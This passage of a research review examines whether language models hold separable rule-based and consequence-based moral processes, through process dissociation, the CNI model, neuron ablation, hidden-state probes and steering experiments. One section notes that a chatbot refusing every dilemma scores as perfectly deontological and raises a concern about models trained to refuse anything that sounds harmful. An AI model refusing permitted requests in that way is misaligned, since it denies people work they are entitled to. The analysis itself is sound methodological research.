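| Random answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |

For the intact model, U = 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 and D = 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86. Removing A cuts D by more than half but does not change U. Removing B nearly eliminates U but does not change D. The claim about removing components requires this pattern of opposite losses.

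The last column gives the usual raw count, the share of incongruent dilemmas in which the model accepts the harm. Without A, outcomes affect the model's answers exactly as much as before, but this share rises from 40% to 72%, which could be mistaken for more concern with saving lives. The model also now accepts 42% of the harms that bring no overall benefit, up from 10%. Without B, D is unchanged, but the share falls to 19%, which could be mistaken for greater aversion to harm. A model so badly damaged that it answers at random scores 50%, so by this measure it looks more utilitarian than the intact model.

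A value of D is hard to interpret without U. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* reports averages of 0.19 for U and 0.47 for D in one sample of people. Answering by coin flip would produce almost the same D, and only the U of zero would show the difference.

Estimating the scores precisely also takes many dilemmas. Conway and Gawronski used ten of each kind. If a researcher gave the intact model ten of each and recorded one answer per dilemma, the standard error of U would be about 0.18, too large to distinguish 0.30 from 0.05 reliably. With 400 of each, it would be about 0.03.

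Even with precise scores, process dissociation cannot show that there are two processes. It calculates two numbers from two rates, so it fits any such data perfectly. A single score like the one described earlier, with some randomness added, fits the invented table just as well. Suppose the log odds of accepting a harm (the logarithm of the chance of accepting divided by the chance of rejecting) are

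w × benefit − c

where the benefit is +1 in incongruent dilemmas and −1 in congruent ones, w is the weight on outcomes, and c is a general reluctance to harm. The intact model has w = 0.90 and c = 1.30. Removing B leaves w = 0.19 and c = 1.66, which is mainly a loss of weight on outcomes. Removing A leaves w = 0.63 and c = −0.31, which is mainly a loss of reluctance. The table is thus evidence of two separable influences on the verdict, but the influences could both feed one calculation.

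### Models that always refuse

A chatbot that answers "no" to every dilemma rejects the harm in both versions, so process dissociation gives it a U of 0 and a D of 1. That is a perfect deontological score, even if the chatbot has no sensitivity to moral norms. This is a concern for models trained to refuse anything that sounds harmful.

In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) illustrate the problem with a different footbridge case. A man is about to fall in front of the trolley. The fall would kill him but save the five workers, and a bystander could prevent it by grabbing his arm. Following the moral norm now requires the bystander to act, while doing nothing would save more lives. Someone who refuses both to push the man in the original case and to grab his arm in this one may simply prefer not to act.

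Their CNI model estimates three quantities: C, sensitivity to consequences; N, sensitivity to moral norms; and I, a general preference for inaction. It uses four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a hospital director could give a student a drug that stops a virus from spreading but will kill her. The virus is deadly to children and elderly people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in another. In the remaining two versions, the director could save the student by taking her out of quarantine, at the risk of spreading the deadly or the mild virus. The chances of answering "no" are

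Norm forbids acting, benefits larger: (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I

Norm forbids acting, costs larger: C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I

Norm requires acting, benefits larger: (1 − C)(1 − N)I

Norm requires acting, costs larger: C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I

Under the CNI model, a chatbot that always says "no" gets C = 0, N = 0 and I = 1, which describes it correctly. Unlike process dissociation, the CNI model can also fail to fit the data. The chatbot's rate of saying "yes" to acting should be higher by C when the benefits are larger than when the costs are larger, whether the norm forbids or requires acting. If the difference is clearly not the same for the two kinds of norm, the model is wrong for those data.

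The extra parameter has changed some conclusions about people. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* (Ng, Luke and Gawronski, 2023) describes two studies in which a distracting task increased the preference for inaction but did not change sensitivity to consequences (C) or to moral norms (N). This makes Conway and Gawronski's result with a similar task less secure. In their own three experiments, Ng and colleagues asked some people to think about reasons before answering and others to go with their gut feelings. Thinking about reasons reliably increased N, but not C. In the first experiment, the number of utilitarian answers did not differ significantly between the two groups, so counting those answers alone would not have revealed the effect. If written reasoning does something similar in language models, thinking mode could make their answers more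 deontological.

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used the CNI questions on language models in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, where copies of a model discussed dilemmas in pairs or threes. All six models they tested became more willing to accept direct harm for a larger benefit, as human groups do. This shift comes from greater sensitivity to consequences in human groups, but in the models it came from lower sensitivity to norms or from greater impartiality between strangers and familiar people. CNI scores describe patterns in the answers, so they don't show which components of a model produced the change.

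### Finding and removing other abilities

Experiments on grammar and reasoning show that researchers can find components for one ability and remove them without destroying the model's other abilities. They also show that this procedure can easily go wrong.

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then selected the 1% of units (individual numbers in a hidden state) that the sentences activated most strongly compared with the non-words. With those units removed, a Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were removed instead. Removing only 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks.

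The same method did much worse on other abilities. To find units for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised units in only four of ten models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 16 models. Removing the units selected for mathematics often impaired theory of mind more than removing the units selected for theory of mind. Removing units with low activity sometimes did more damage than removing highly active ones.

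A later study by Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, succeeded with a different way of choosing components. They used pairs of questions with different correct answers, such as one that calls for "are" after "keys" and one that calls for "is" after "key". They gave each feed-forward neuron the score

(activity on the original − activity on the altered version) × effect of the neuron's activity on the answer

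Suppose a neuron's activity is 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activity adds 0.4 to the preference for "are". Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that responds strongly to plurals but has no effect on the verb scores zero. The earlier method could have selected such a neuron, because it measured only activity.

Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models, then disrupted those neurons while the model did a different task. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks were from the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not. Disrupting the neurons for language reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in the other domains by less than 0.5%. The pattern held in all six models, which is strong evidence that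 ablation can separate abilities in a language model.

The study by Han and colleagues provides much less evidence about moral judgment. Its social domain included two tasks on moral judgment and social appropriateness, alongside tasks on emotions, beliefs and relationships. The social neurons had the weakest effects within their own domain, a drop of 7.9% compared with 2.0% in other domains. The study did not look for divisions within moral judgment, and any such division would probably have smaller effects than the one between language and arithmetic.

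Wu and colleagues looked for separate Chinese and English neurons in 17 models, and their results are a warning for a search of that kind. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more than English in every model, but removing the English neurons harmed English more than Chinese in only five, so only five showed a full double dissociation. They then repeated the test on nine models, ranking neurons by the difference in their activity between the languages instead of by their estimated effect on the model's errors. This time, removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese more in only seven of the nine models, and removing the English neurons harmed English more in seven as well.

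Wu and colleagues also added the two selectivities together, and the sum was reliably positive in all 17 models. A positive sum doesn't establish a double dissociation, because one large effect can outweigh a failure in the other direction. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the selectivity was +8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, so the sum was +4.6 even though removing "English" neurons harmed Chinese more than English. A study of moral judgment would need to report both losses separately, under more than one way of choosing components.

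### How far the comparison with brain damage goes

Ablation avoids two problems with evidence from patients. McCormick's and Koenigs's patients were hard to compare because the healthy control groups in the two studies accepted harm at different rates. A language model serves as its own control, since researchers can test it on the same dilemmas before and after the damage. They can also test it immediately afterward, whereas patients may have had years to adapt to their injuries.

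All components share the residual stream, so removing a head in layer 10 changes the input to every later layer. The verdict may then change because the head carried moral information, or because the later layers received a hidden state unlike those they normally process. This is why Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, criticise ablations that set activity to zero. Han and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by replacing each neuron's activity with its activity on the altered question, and they got similar results when they used zeros or averages instead.

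Because the stream is shared, one head could also carry both "five will live" and "you would have to push him", written in different directions. Removing the whole head would weaken both considerations, so the model would appear to have a single process. Removing one direction at a time might separate the two considerations.

Redundancy can hide a process too. If two heads each supply enough information for a refusal, removing either one alone changes nothing. Hanna and colleagues note that removing part of a mechanism can be enough to harm performance, so researchers may stop before they have found the rest. They recommend also checking that the components are sufficient, meaning that they can do the task when the others are disabled. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components counteract the removal of earlier ones, which is called self-repair. If the model compensates more for losing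 set A than for losing set B, A will look less important than it is.

Moretto's measurements of skin conductance showed that vmPFC patients lacked an emotional response, and this evidence did not depend on the patients' verdicts. A language model also has no body, so researchers cannot check in this way whether set A carries anything like aversion. They could look for internal representations of emotion, but they would then need separate evidence that those representations affect the verdict.

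Even a perfect double dissociation would not by itself show that a model has two moral processes. Wu and colleagues found one between Chinese and English in five models, but the two groups of neurons may hold different vocabulary for the same process of predicting the next word. Sets A and B could likewise supply different information to a single moral calculation. To argue for two processes, researchers would have to show that each set can support a verdict without the other. With A removed, for instance, the model should still accept and reject harms sensibly based on their outcomes, and with B removed it should still distinguish forbidden acts from permitted ones. Failing to find a double dissociation would not rule out two processes either, because redundancy or overlapping components could hide them.

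### Controls

The simplest control is to remove an equal number of random components, preferably from the same layers. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, show why the number of units removed matters. Removing the 0.5% of units that responded most to grammar lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Removing 5% lowered scores by 15.17% for the grammar units and 12.72% for random ones. The larger ablation did nearly three times as much damage, but most of that damage had little to do with which units were removed.

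Researchers also need non-moral tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand the input, so it fails every task given in words, which would include moral judgment. For set B in the worked example, researchers could check whether the model can still tell which of two harmless outcomes is better, like the patients who chose between twenty bushels of turnips and ten. For set A, they could test judgments about bad manners or careless work. Liga and colleagues made comparisons of this kind and found that the heads behind moral verdicts were just as important for other judgments of conduct.

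They also found that nearly every head has a larger effect on moral prompts than on other prompts, which makes almost any head look specialised for morality. Comparing each head's share of the total effect corrects for this. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.6 out of a total of 3.0 on moral prompts, and 0.2 out of 1.0 on prompts about manners. Its raw effect is three times as large on the moral prompts, but its share is 20% in both cases.

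Steering experiments need to compare competing targets. Wu and colleagues counted a direction for Paris as specific only if it made words about Paris more likely relative to words about, say, Tokyo, the Tokyo direction did the opposite, and random directions did neither. A "utilitarian" direction should be tested the same way against other moral frameworks, since it might only make the model more likely to agree.

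Finally, researchers should choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another. Among thousands of neurons, some will seem to respond more strongly to one kind of dilemma by chance. Wu and colleagues took neurons that had seemed highly selective for single concepts and tested them on new examples. In a representative model, their selectivity score fell from about 6 to about 2. The same rule applies to choosing the layer and strength of a steering vector, because reporting the best of many combinations also selects for chance results.

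### Comparing instant and reasoned verdicts

A model uses the same weights in instant mode and thinking mode, so "different components" can only mean that the verdict depends on some components in one mode but not in the other. The test is the double dissociation between instant and reasoned verdicts outlined earlier. A dissociation in only one direction would not be enough.

Finding components whose removal changes instant verdicts but not reasoned ones would, on its own, be weak evidence of two separate processes. Suppose an attention head carries the number five from the dilemma to the token where the model answers. Removing the head might change the instant verdict. In thinking mode, the model may already have written "five workers will die" in its reasoning, so the final forward pass could get the number from there. The reasoned verdict would then survive even if both modes weigh the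 number in the same way.

Finding only components whose removal changes reasoned verdicts would also be ambiguous. A reasoned answer can come after hundreds of tokens, so it depends more on attention heads that retrieve information from much earlier in the text. Removing those heads should also damage reasoned answers to arithmetic problems. Researchers would need to run both ablations on non-moral questions and show that the moral verdicts changed more than this general effect predicts.

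The timing of the ablation also matters. Researchers can remove a component either just while the model writes its reasoning or just while it produces the final answer. If the verdict changes only when the component is removed during the reasoning, the component affected what the model wrote, and the answer may then have followed from that text through the same components that produce instant answers. Deliberation in the model would then consist of giving one process better input. AlKhamissi and colleagues and Han and colleagues scored answers that the models gave without any written reasoning, so their results can't help decide this.

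## Reading rule-based and consequence-based framing from hidden states

Of the studies that look for moral distinctions inside language models, Shi's is the most similar in form to a neuropsychological double dissociation. It finds two directions in the hidden states, one for the framing of a question and one for the correct answer. But both directions track properties of the prompt, and the evidence that these properties affect the verdict through separate processes is weak.

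### Two directions in three models

Each item in Shi's dataset is a short scenario followed by a question about whether an action is acceptable. Rule-framed questions cite a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, while consequence-framed questions include the phrase "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The scenarios and correct answers come from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, three existing collections of moral situations. Shi included equal numbers of items for each of the four combinations of framing and correct answer ("acceptable" or "unacceptable").

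The dataset has 1,452 items. Shi used 720 to find the directions, 240 to choose a layer and 240 to test the results, and wrote another 32 by hand with new wording. The other 220 are legal questions that Shi did not use for the reported results.

The three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, are chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each item, Shi recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and trained a linear probe to predict the framing from it. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a vector with as many entries as the hidden state. The framing direction is this vector scaled to length one. A second probe, trained to predict the correct answer, gave what this report calls the answer direction.

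Every item then has a score on each direction. The table gives the correlations between these scores and the labels at the layer Shi selected for each model.

| Model | Layer | Framing direction and framing | Framing direction and correct answer | Answer direction and correct answer | Scores on the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
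| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Shi computed these correlations on the items used to train the probes, which inflates them. But in Qwen both probes also classified all 240 test items correctly, so the hidden states clearly contain the information the probes were trained to detect. The results also rule out the possibility that the models place everything on a single scale of strictness, with rule-framed questions and forbidden acts both at the strict end. If they did, any direction that separated the two framings would also have separated permitted acts from forbidden ones.

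The design almost guarantees the near-zero correlations in the last column, so they are much less informative than they look. Suppose a perfect framing probe scores rule-framed items +1 and consequence-framed items −1, and a perfect answer probe scores permitted acts +1 and forbidden acts −1. The product of the two scores is +1 in two cells and −1 in the other two. Because the cells are the same size, the products average zero, and the correlation is zero. Two good probes would give the same result if the design crossed a question's language with the day of the week it mentions. Shi also calls the two directions orthogonal (at right angles), but these correlations are between the items' scores, and directions that aren't at right angles can also give uncorrelated scores.

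### What steering changed

Shi next added the framing direction to Qwen's hidden state at layer 10 and measured how the verdict changed. Shi scored the verdict as the log probability of answers such as "acceptable" and "yes" minus the log probability of answers such as "unacceptable" and "no". A shift of +2 multiplies the odds of acceptance by about 7.4, which would raise a 10% chance of accepting to about 45%.

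| Question | Correct answer | Framing direction | Mean shift toward acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-framed | Acceptable | Added | +2.03 |
| Rule-framed | Unacceptable | Added | +2.88 |
| Consequence-framed | Acceptable | Subtracted | −0.64 |
| Consequence-framed | Unacceptable | Subtracted | −1.38 |

Shi added the direction for rule-framed questions and subtracted it for consequence-framed ones, so the opposite signs do not show that steering has opposite effects on the two kinds of question. All four rows fit a single effect, in which adding the direction makes the model more accepting and subtracting it makes it less so. Shi reports elsewhere in the paper that adding the direction raised acceptance in all four cells.

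Another set of measurements in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the first. In a comparison of ten layers, adding the direction at layer 10 with the same strength lowered acceptance of rule-framed items by 1.08 when the act was acceptable and by 0.08 when it was not. It raised acceptance of consequence-framed items by 0.92 and 1.21, respectively. The direction affects the verdict, but it is uncertain whether it raises or lowers acceptance of rule-framed items.

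Part of the effect is also not specific to the framing direction. At a somewhat lower strength, that direction moved the verdict by 1.72 on average, while two random directions moved it by 0.78 and 0.64. Xu and Sun (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* that Shi did not compare the framing direction with one for a competing way of framing the question. That control can matter a great deal, since Xu and Sun's own vectors for rival moral frameworks had almost the same effects.

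A larger difficulty is that Shi measured only one outcome, the acceptability of an act. Steering along either the framing direction or the answer direction changed it, though on items with acceptable acts the answer direction changed it only about half as much. Studies of dissociation in patients compare two abilities. To dissociate two processes here, Shi would have needed a second outcome that one direction affects and the other does not.

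### The conflict pairs

Shi's best attempt at a more specific test uses ten pairs of hand-written questions whose correct answers depend on the framing. In one pair, a doctor with a single dose of a rare medicine must choose between a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list and a 10-year-old who has decades ahead of her. Each question is whether it is acceptable to treat the 70-year-old. The rule-framed version adds that the doctor must follow the waiting list, so the correct answer is "acceptable". The consequence-framed version adds that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, so the correct answer is "unacceptable".

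Without steering, Qwen got four of the ten rule-framed questions right and eight of the ten consequence-framed ones. With the framing direction added, it got seven of the rule-framed questions right. None of its answers to the consequence-framed questions changed, although their average shift toward acceptance was large (+2.61). Shi argues that a general bias toward acceptance would have changed answers under both framings.

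A general bias toward acceptance could produce the same result. Suppose steering adds 2.6 to the log odds of acceptance on every question. A hesitant "no" at −1 becomes a "yes" at 1.6, while a confident "no" at −5 is still a "no" at −2.4. If the other pairs resemble the one about the medicine, "yes" is usually correct for the rule-framed questions and "no" for the consequence-framed ones. A uniform push toward "yes" would then correct some rule-framed errors and leave the confident consequence-framed answers unchanged. Shi also attributes the unchanged answers to the model's high confidence on those questions. The contrast rests on only three changed answers. Shi acknowledges that the sample is too small for a definitive claim, but the paper's introduction and conclusion both overstate the result by saying it rules out a general acceptance bias.

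### Order of steering and ablation

Two further experiments test more directly whether the pathways are separate. In one, Shi steered along both directions, at layers 5 and 10, then reversed the order and compared the results. The order should matter little if the two directions act through independent mechanisms. Reversing it changed the result by 0.719 on average, compared with an average of 0.915 for 100 pairs of random directions. Shi reports this as highly significant, but about 8% of the random pairs depended even less on the order. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, which is weak evidence for independent pathways.

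In the other experiment, an ablation, Shi removed the part of the layer 10 hidden state that lay along each direction and found almost no selective change in the verdicts. Shi attributes this to the model encoding the same information redundantly, so that other components make up for the loss. That may be right, since later layers could also have picked up the framing again from the words of the question. But the result fits equally well with a model that hardly uses these directions. Shi concludes that steering along the framing direction is enough to shift a verdict, but does not claim that the model needs the direction to reach one.

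### Framing or wording?

To check whether the probe had learned only the wording of the questions, Shi trained it on all but one source of items and tested it on the one left out. It scored 100% on Social Chemistry 101, 90% on Moral Stories and 100% on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It scored only 51.7%, close to chance, on the deontology part of ETHICS.

The failure on the deontology items suggests that the probe relies on familiar wording more than on the distinction in meaning. In the other three sources, the framings differ visibly from the start of the question. In the deontology items, both begin with an excuse (such as "Given that the towels make me itchy") and differ only at the end, where one asks whether the excuse justifies setting aside a moral rule and the other asks whether the circumstances make the action acceptable. Shi reports an average accuracy of 96.7% for the other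 three sources and 85.4% when the deontology items are included. The sources also contain different proportions of rule-framed and consequence-framed items, so a probe can do fairly well by recognising which source an item came from.

On the 32 hand-written items, a harder test, the probe classified 19 framings correctly (59.4%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. A simple keyword list scored 75%. Two classifiers that learned word frequencies from the training items scored 50% and 43.8%. Shi takes the probe's advantage over these two as a sign that it captures something beyond the statistics of the training templates, but 32 items provide only slight evidence for this.

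The most relevant test for the question of two processes is whether the framing direction tracks the way a model reasons when it isn't told how. Shi gave the models neutral prompts, compared their scores on the direction with the style of reasoning they adopted, and found no sign of a link (correlation −0.056, p = 0.79). Those figures imply only about 25 prompts, too few to reliably detect a correlation weaker than about 0.4, so a modest link remains possible.

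Shi is suitably cautious about what the directions mean, writing that a model that separates the two conditions has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory". Shi calls the finding "moral reasoning style sensitivity" and leaves open whether the models have internalised any style of reasoning. The data support this limited claim, though even "reasoning style" may be too strong a term for the results on the hand-written items.

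### Probes for five ethical frameworks

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, used the ETHICS benchmark instead of labelling questions by style. The benchmark has separate sets of items for deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. For each set, they trained a probe to predict the correct answers from the hidden state, then tested it on the other four. If a model reduces ethics to one dimension from good to bad, a probe trained on any set should work on all of them.

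Probes trained on one moral framework did not transfer reliably to others in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes reached accuracies between 84% (utilitarianism) and 95% (virtue) on the sets they were trained on. But the deontology probe scored 67% on the virtue items, and the commonsense probe scored 51% on the justice items, no better than guessing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models keep the frameworks partly distinct and partly entangled.

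The sets also differ in question format. The utilitarian task is to choose the preferable of two scenarios. The deontology task is to judge whether a scenario should occur, given an excuse. The virtue task is to decide whether a behaviour reflects a certain trait, which is closer to a question about the meaning of "honest" or "brave" than to a moral verdict. A probe could therefore fail to transfer from commonsense morality to justice because the model handles the two frameworks differently, or because the probe was trained on one question format and tested on another. Xu and colleagues argue that surface cues would produce uniform transfer. That holds for cues that all five sets share, but some formats are more alike than others, which alone would make transfer uneven.

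Two later checks support the worry about format. When Xu and colleagues reworded items without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated only weakly. Steering models along the probes' directions changed how often they chose option A over option B but did not improve their ethical accuracy. The researchers conclude that the probes partly detect the benchmark's templates.

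#### Disagreement and uncertain answers

The same study contains a more interesting attempt to connect the probes to behaviour. If a model holds a deontological and a utilitarian assessment at once, its answers might waver when the two conflict. For each scenario, Xu and colleagues took the two probes' probabilities, d for deontology and u for utilitarianism, and computed

conflict = |d − u| × the lower of the two confidences

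where the confidence of a probe is twice the distance of its probability from 0.5. With d = 0.9 and u = 0.2, the confidences are 0.8 and 0.6, so the conflict is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With u = 0.5, the utilitarian probe has no confidence at all and the conflict is zero.

They then had each model answer high-conflict and low-conflict scenarios ten times each and measured the entropy of its choices, which is 0 if all ten answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. Entropy rose with conflict in all three models, with correlations of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. So conflict accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in entropy, and probably less across all scenarios, because comparing only the top and bottom quarters tends to inflate a correlation.

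Two competing assessments would produce this pattern, but so could hard or ambiguous scenarios that make both the probes and the model less reliable, and Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty. Disagreement between the probes is also hard to interpret. Every scenario comes in one format, so at least one of the two probes is applied to a kind of question it wasn't trained on, and Xu and colleagues found that probes stayed highly confident on unfamiliar sets even when they were wrong. When two probes confidently disagree, one may be wrong because the format is unfamiliar. A later study by the same team makes separate frameworks look even less likely. According to Xu and Sun, directions for different moral systems could substitute for one another when the team intervened on them.

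### Conflict without a verdict

If competing considerations do coexist in the hidden state, the model may or may not have already weighed them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined this using dilemmas between "moral foundations", six kinds of concern that some psychologists consider basic to morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. These foundations do not correspond to rules and consequences, but a dilemma between care and authority resembles one between consequences and rules. In one example, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more of agony.

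Reblitz-Richardson found a direction for each foundation by training a probe to separate sentences about it from matched neutral sentences. The same method gave a direction for each of the 15 possible pairs of conflicting foundations, using 20 dilemmas per pair. Reblitz-Richardson then calculated how much of each pair's direction, such as care–authority, consists of the directions for its two foundations.

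On average, the two relevant foundations accounted for 11.8% of a dilemma direction, compared with 4.4% for pairs of foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The two foundations contributed almost equally to that 11.8%. Their balance averaged 0.486, where 0.5 is perfectly even, and 14 of the 15 pairs fell between 0.40 and 0.58. A larger model from the same family gave similar results. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the balance as a sign that the models represent the conflict itself, before any resolution.

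The equal contributions show that neither concern has displaced the other in these directions. They are weaker evidence that the model has yet to resolve the dilemmas. Each direction summarises 20 scenarios, so if a model resolved half of them in favour of care and half in favour of authority, the average would still look balanced. The probes also learned to tell dilemmas from neutral text. A verdict would not help with that task, so there was little reason for the directions to reflect one. The dilemmas were statements that did not ask for a verdict, and the models were base models, which continue text and have not been trained as assistants.

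The remaining 88% or so of each dilemma direction lies outside the two foundations. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that part of it captures tension and trade-offs, but also finds that some of it reflects style, because the dilemmas are short narratives and the sentences about single foundations are plain statements. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that text about two conflicting moral concerns leaves traces of both in the hidden state, in roughly equal measure. A single process that weighs one concern against the other would also need both as inputs.

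### Does vocabulary select the features?

Shi's probe and those of Xu and colleagues both depended on wording. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* that wording also affects the model's own processing. On their account, the prompt's vocabulary determines which family of internal features dominates (medical, legal, mathematical and so on), and the model then forms its answer within that frame. If so, moral processing would vary with the subject of the dilemma rather than divide into one intuitive and one deliberative pathway.

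One study ran 54 moral prompts through a language model and ranked its neurons by activity, using a tool that attaches an automatically generated description to each neuron. Neurons whose descriptions mention ethics made up about 5% of the active ones whatever the prompt, but their rank varied more. In 31 versions of the trolley problem, the highest-ranked ethics neuron was typically third. It was 78th when a prompt asked the model to rank the moral foundations, a task that uses plenty of moral vocabulary but requires no decision. Changing how the trolley was diverted (by a lever, a laser sensor or a hypnotised bystander, for example) reshuffled the eight most active neurons more than changing who was on the tracks.

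Word overlap alone would also produce that last result, because a neuron that responds to lasers will be active when the prompt mentions one. Dasdan and colleagues list this among four alternatives they cannot exclude. The other three are that medical or legal features might be a proper part of reasoning about a medical or legal dilemma, that the model might just be comparing five with one, and that training might have made it cautious about judging between groups of people. They did not remove or alter anything inside the model, and their October revision presents frame conditioning only as a hypothesis to test.

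The measurements are also noisy. For two prompts that differed only in spacing, the highest-ranked ethics neuron was fourth in one and second in the other, and the prompts shared only six of their ten most active neurons. The tool also combines activity from the prompt with activity from the model's response, so an ethics neuron might rank highly because the dilemma activated it or because the model used moral words in its answer. A comparison of intuitive and deliberative processing needs to distinguish between these two causes.

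### What decodability establishes about two pathways

To answer a question about a rule, a model has to encode that the question is about a rule. Researchers should therefore expect to decode the framing from its hidden states whether the model uses one process to reach moral verdicts or several, so successful decoding is weak evidence for either possibility.

The one-score system described earlier stores the net number of lives saved and the number of "personal" features of the harm, and computes a single score from them. Suppose researchers test it on dilemmas where the harm saves a net one or four lives and has two or three personal features, with all four combinations equally common. A probe could read either number perfectly, the two numbers would be uncorrelated across the dilemmas, and adding to the stored number of lives would push every verdict toward acceptance. The system would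 reproduce the core of Shi's dissociation even though it has only one process.

Ablation would also clearly affect the system, but it had no clear effect on Qwen. With the weights used before (a = 1 and b = 1.5), the system accepts only the dilemmas with four lives saved and two personal features. Deleting the number of personal features makes it accept every dilemma. Removing decodable information can have a much smaller effect in a real model. When Liga and colleagues removed the direction that carries the kind of norm at stake, moral verdicts weakened by between 2% and 11% in seven of the eight models they tested.

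Decodability rules out some simple accounts, such as a single scale of strictness, and gives researchers candidate directions to remove or alter. It provides little evidence about speed or deliberation in any of these experiments, because Shi and Xu and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and Reblitz-Richardson's models were not answering a question.

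## Steering a model toward one ethical framework

Decoding alone can't show which information a model uses, so several teams have changed models' internal activity to make them reason from one ethical framework instead of another. If a model handles two frameworks separately, researchers should be able to strengthen one without strengthening the other.

In these experiments, "utilitarian" and "deontological" describe the reasons a model gives, not its verdict. In Xu and Sun's example, a utilitarian and a Kantian deontologist may both refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because the lie uses the friend as a tool and the utilitarian because it does more harm than good.

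An early paper, *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models* (Tlaie, 2024), reported reliably steering a model toward different schools of ethics. A classifier assigned each response to one school. Xu and Sun object that a single label can't show that a response applies two frameworks more strongly than before. The same objection applies to a more elaborate method from 2026.

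### Finding and blocking a branch

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) hypothesise that the same attention heads might supply information for both frameworks, while different feed-forward neurons process it. They call a layer where this happens a "branch point", and blocking one branch there should favour the other framework. They tested this method, convergent-divergent routing, on the chat models Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

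To find the heads, they trained one probe per framework on each head's output at the last token. The probes predicted the correct answers to 18,200 deontology items and 13,700 utilitarianism items from the ETHICS benchmark. They kept the heads whose probe predictions correlated with the correct answers above a threshold (0.40 in Llama), and counted a head as shared if it met the threshold for both frameworks. The correct answer to a utilitarianism item is the more pleasant of two situations, so a head could meet the threshold by encoding pleasantness. It could also do so by encoding the benchmark's templates, which the probes of Xu and colleagues partly relied on.

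Yuan and colleagues chose the neurons without any moral examples. A model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, which it compares with the final hidden state to score that token. They gave each neuron the score

score = neuron's input weights · output vector of the framework's name

where the name is "deontology" or "utilitarianism", and the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. A neuron with a high score responds strongly when the hidden state already points toward the word. In Llama, they kept the neurons that scored at least half a standard deviation above their layer's average. They used only the first token of each name, which could be a fragment as uninformative as "de".

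To steer a model toward utilitarian reasoning, the method calculates what input the neurons at each branch point would receive without the shared heads. It gives this reduced input only to neurons that are in the deontology set and not in the utilitarianism set. If such a neuron has an activity of 1.2 with its full input and 0.3 with the reduced input, the edited model uses 0.3. Every other neuron works as usual, and the affected neurons still receive signals from the other heads, so the intervention is gentler than head ablation.

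Yuan and colleagues counted any layer with a shared head as a branch point unless its two sets of neurons were identical. By this standard, 25 of Llama's 32 layers were branch points, as were 24 layers in Vicuna and 17 in Yi. In Llama, each set contained about 30% of a layer's neurons, and about 10% of the neurons were in both. Two sets of that size chosen independently would share about 9%. In Yi, the overlap was almost exactly what would be expected by chance. Two unrelated words would probably diverge just as much, so the divergence is not evidence that the model has separate routes for the two frameworks.

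### What blocking a branch did

Yuan and colleagues tested the edited models on 495 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The prompt asked for a verdict, followed by one sentence of justification beginning "From a", then the name of a framework, then "perspective". They measured the model's preference at the point where it had to name the framework:

U = p(utilitarianism) / (p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology))

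where each p is the probability of the word's first token. The table gives the average U.

| Model | No edit | Deontology branch blocked | Utilitarianism branch blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 62% | 84% | 20% |
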